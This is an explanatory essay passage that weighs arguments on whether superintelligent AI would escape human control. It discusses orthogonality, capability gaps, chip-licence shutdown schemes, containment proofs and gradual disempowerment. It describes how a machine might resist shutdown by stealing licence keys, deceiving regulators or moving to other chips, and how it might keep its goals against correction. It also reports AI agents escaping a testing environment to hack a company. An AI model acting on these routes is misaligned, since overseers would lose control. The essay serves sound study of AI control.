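They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first premise, about the intelligence explosion, it means general intelligence, which covers the whole range of human thought and more. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to effectively pursue a goal set by someone else. If so, the conclusion doesn't follow, for the same reason that an argument fails when a campaigner switches between two meanings of "superintelligence".

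They argue that using one meaning of intelligence in both premises still leaves one premise doubtful. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second is doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and change them, and a machine that greatly exceeded people could presumably do the same. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the first is doubtful. For example, DeepMind's AlphaGo was better than any person at Go, but it had no information about the world outside the board and threatened nobody.

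Müller and Cannon then imagine an improved AlphaGo that does understand the world. People who fear AI expect it to have thoughts such as "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. They ask why a machine that can look beyond the game to consider its electricity supply would not also consider whether the game is worth winning.

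Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. The machine could certainly consider whether winning matters, but it would need a standard to judge by, and its only standard is its current goal. A paperclip maximiser that wondered whether to protect ecosystems instead would ask which choice led to more paperclips, and would usually conclude that it should keep wanting paperclips.

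A paperclip maximiser could still change its goal in unusual cases. Häggström imagines a more powerful machine that threatens to destroy every paperclip it can find unless the maximiser adopts conservation as its goal, and promises 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The maximiser agrees because changing its goal will result in more paperclips.

He also argues that more intelligence can make a thought harder to accept. A very intelligent machine would be less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", it is also false that keeping promises is better than breaking them, other things being equal, and the machine would reject that claim for the same reason.

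Müller and Cannon's illustration supports the view they oppose more than they intend. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier who follows orders, and general intelligence to a general who keeps redefining the problem and may give up one battle to win the war. The general is much more flexible than the soldier, but she changes only her methods and never asks whether the war is worth winning. Her example suggests that someone can think very broadly about means without questioning the end they serve.

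Häggström accepts that his reply would fail if three disputed philosophical claims were all true: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that any such agent who knows them will act on them. He doubts that all three are true, but he doesn't rule it out. He also concedes that his defence is slightly circular, since it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal. His argument requires only that the risk isn't zero, and he puts it at around 10% over the next hundred years.

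Whichever side is right about extinction, Müller and Cannon's objection gives little reason to expect that people would keep control. A machine that rejected its assigned goal after thinking about ethics would no longer be following its operators' instructions. They would keep control if it decided that it should obey them anyway, but if it decided that they were wrong, it might resist them for excellent moral reasons. Those reasons might not favour people. Häggström cites Bostrom's discussion of what would follow if the true morality were to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence that acted on it might convert all available matter, including us, into whatever experiences the most pleasure per kilogram.

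The reconstruction also assumes the point at issue, because its first premise includes the claim that people could not control the machine. Müller and Cannon support that claim with one short remark that it is hard to control entities more intelligent than oneself.

### Whether it would prevail

Russell supports that remark with a comparison in *Human Compatible* (2019). The ancestors of today's gorillas were also our ancestors. Gorillas are stronger than we are, but their survival now depends on what we do, mainly because we are more intelligent. We endanger them by clearing forests for other purposes, even though most of us don't hate them. If we build machines more intelligent than ourselves, our position may resemble theirs.

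The comparison between humans and gorillas shows that greater intelligence *can* lead to power over another species without any hostility. It is weaker evidence about whether humans would lose control of AI, because gorillas didn't design us, choose our goals, test us before release or have a way to shut us down.

MIRI adds that the gap in ability could be large and open quickly. In about a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. AlphaGo Zero, a later program, surpassed every human player within three days of starting from nothing. MIRI also notes that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. A machine wouldn't necessarily think ten million times faster, since a single thought may take a huge number of switches, but there is no obvious reason for it to be limited to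 our speed.

Loss of control also follows partly from MIRI's definition of superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, "including economic, scientific, and military ones". A machine with greater military capacity than humanity could presumably win a fight with us, almost by definition. The definition leaves open whether a machine that was only better at thinking would have that capacity.

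Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that loss of control follows from greater intelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have roughly the same brains as people ten thousand years ago but far more power, because they have better knowledge, tools and institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think policy should aim to stop AI systems from acquiring power, for example by giving each system only the permissions its job requires. They also expect AI to have little advantage over trained people in some areas that matter for a takeover, such as persuasion and predicting political events, because chance limits how well anyone can do. Genewein and colleagues treat the "normal technology" picture as one of several possible futures.

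The chess program Stockfish will beat a competent amateur from the usual starting position, but it will lose to the same amateur if it starts with only its king, because skill can't make up for the missing pieces. Similarly, a superintelligence that controlled no money, machines or people might be unable to escape human control.

The best reply is that intelligence can be used to gain resources. A system that makes valuable discoveries can earn money, and one that writes excellent software can gain access to computers. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* uses historical analogies to argue that once a machine is better than people at planning, persuasion and coordination, it gains the leverage to take over resources and institutions. The argument is plausible for a machine already at work throughout the economy. The historical support is weaker, since many conquerors were no more intelligent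 than the people they conquered. They had better weapons or more allies, or they brought diseases to which their victims had no immunity. Those cases fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view at least as well.

People would also have AI to help them. Genewein and colleagues expect cyber attackers and defenders to use more AI as it gets cheaper. A machine more intelligent than any person would then have to prevail against both people and other machines, some of which might be nearly as capable. This helps only if people can trust those other machines, which is again a problem of control.

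An AGI that could prevail over people would not necessarily want to dominate them. *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that a misaligned AGI would probably cooperate with people or deliberately avoid them, and would be quite unlikely to subjugate or eradicate them. But the patterns it relies on concern agents powerful enough to hurt each other, so they become less relevant as the gap in ability grows. People negotiate with neighbouring countries, for example, but not with ants. And an AGI that successfully avoided us would still be out of our control, even if it never harmed us.

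In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes gaining power from taking it away from others. Bales uses "power" for whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives, such as money or control of useful technology. Bales mostly assumes that AI systems will acquire a lot of power and asks whether this would disempower people. It need not, because an AI system that earned billions from new medicines would gain power, but governments would still have their armies and the patients would be healthier.

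### Whether people could design it to be controllable

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, thinks that no design would be good enough. His essay *Control Inversion* (2025) defines "meaningful human control" as people's ability to understand a system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Aguirre argues that such control over a superintelligence is essentially unattainable, partly because people would be trying to control an opponent that is faster and more strategic than they are. The AI research newsletter Import AI quotes his conclusion that as AI becomes more intelligent and autonomous, it will "more and more absorb power" instead of granting it as a tool does.

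The speed problem exists even if the machine is friendly. If a machine thinks a thousand times faster than its operator, each hour the operator spends checking a plan gives the machine the equivalent of six weeks to think. The operator either slows the machine down enormously or approves plans without understanding them.

But requiring all five properties is a strict test of control. Company directors can't read their employees' minds or rewrite their goals, yet most people would say that they have some control over the company. A machine that nobody fully understood would fail Aguirre's test even if anyone could switch it off. His argument is more convincing as a case against *complete* control than as proof that people would lose all control.

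Aguirre (2025) himself describes a fairly strong form of shutdown in *Chapter 8: How to not build AGI*, from an earlier essay. Specialised AI chips could contain security features that let them run only with permission. A regulator would license a certain amount of computing, and the chips would stop when it ran out. If each licence lasted an hour, a machine that refused to cooperate would have at most an hour left on those chips, and nobody would have to reach a switch. To keep running, it would have to obtain a new licence, by stealing the regulator's keys or deceiving the people who issued it, or move to chips without the feature. Other features could limit a chip's speed or the number of chips it could connect to. Aguirre's main purpose is to stop anyone from building superintelligence, but the proposal shows that some controls don't depend on outwitting the machine at the last moment.

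### What no procedure can decide

Some people think that mathematics has already settled the matter. The Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines* announced a result by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They imagined a perfect safety checker, which would examine any program and its input and always decide correctly whether running it would harm people. They then proved that no such checker can exist:

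1. Suppose there is a perfect checker.
2. Take any program T that is sealed off from the world, and write a new program that runs T and then, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm only if T finishes, so the checker's verdict on it reveals whether T finishes.
4. The mathematician Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can decide this for every program, so the perfect checker is impossible.

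The proof is correct, but it doesn't depend on intelligence. A program a few lines long could try one set of whole numbers after another until it found a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, and then delete every file on the computer. This program is about as unintelligent as a program can be, yet until Andrew Wiles completed his proof of the theorem in the 1990s, nobody could be certain whether it would ever delete anything. If the result showed that superintelligence can't be controlled, it would show the same about ordinary software, which engineers control every day.

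Alfonseca and colleagues connect the theorem with superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program. An ordinary laptop can also do this, within the limits of its memory.

Like Majumdar's argument from Rice's theorem, the proof rules out only a procedure that works for *every* program. People usually need the answer for a particular program, and they often find it. We know from Wiles's proof that the Fermat program is harmless. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, gives the even simpler example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. CSER compares the theorem to the fact that no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, although we can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem.

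A checker can also be safe without being perfect if it allows only the programs it can prove harmless. It would refuse some harmless programs, as it would have refused the Fermat program in 1980, but it would never allow a harmful one. Alfonseca and colleagues rule out this approach by definition, because they call a machine "containable" only if the control allows everything there is no reason to think harmful.

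They do discuss such methods, known as formal verification, but think these methods would be useless for superintelligence. The methods work for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change must take in the state of the whole world. CSER answers that even a machine better than people at every task they routinely face wouldn't have to run arbitrary programs, so engineers could build it not to.

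CSER is right about the logic, but the practical problem is still severe. A modern AI model consists of billions of numbers adjusted by training, and nobody designed it to be easy to check. Nobody has a definition of "harm to people" exact enough to use in a proof, either. Engineers can more easily verify the ordinary software around a model. For example, they might prove that the program connecting it to a power station can send only 12 approved commands, whatever the model outputs. That would limit what the model could do to the power station directly, but it would not limit what the model's output could persuade the staff to do.

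### Unpredictable moves and predictable results

Control doesn't require perfect prediction. You can't predict Stockfish's moves, because if you could, you would be able to play as well as it does. But you can predict the result with great confidence. If Stockfish is rated 2,000 points above you, you can expect to score about one point in 100,000 games under the standard rating formula.

The same is true of machines that serve our goals. A passenger may not know which route a navigation program will choose and still be confident of arriving. A superintelligent doctor might prescribe treatments that no human doctor would have thought of, and its patients might reliably recover. People who can't follow a machine's reasoning therefore haven't necessarily lost control of it.

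But we can predict Stockfish's results only because we know its goal and because the rules limit it to legal chess moves. If someone had secretly changed the program to try to lose, its individual moves would still be hard to predict, but the result would be completely different. With a more general machine, confidence about the result depends on knowing its aims and having seen it succeed in similar circumstances. Greater intelligence makes the machine more likely to achieve its aims, which is good only if we want the same result.

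### Losing control without superintelligence

Loss of control doesn't imply greater intelligence either, because people can lose control of things much less intelligent than they are. In 1935 Australians imported about a hundred cane toads to eat the beetles in their sugar cane. There are now millions of toads, and nobody knows how to get rid of them.

Loss of control can happen with AI too. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that nobody had classed as superintelligent escaped their testing environment and hacked another company, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment, launched their own hack* (2026).

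Ability still matters. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026 in a review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but redacted nothing.

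If that judgement is right, more capable models will be more dangerous unless safeguards and training also improve. The judgement is some of the better evidence that ability and loss of control are connected, because it concerns real rather than hypothetical systems. It does not settle whether control will be lost, since developers can improve both safeguards and training.

People might also give up control without any struggle. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how this could happen. Governments and companies listen to people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over more of this work, that need shrinks, and people's influence may shrink with it. This could happen even if no machine has hostile aims and no single system exceeds all human intelligence.

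Each handover of work to an AI system might be sensible. A hospital that lets an AI system schedule its operations may treat more patients, but after ten years it may have no staff left who know how to schedule them. The managers could still switch the system off, but they would have to cancel the operations.
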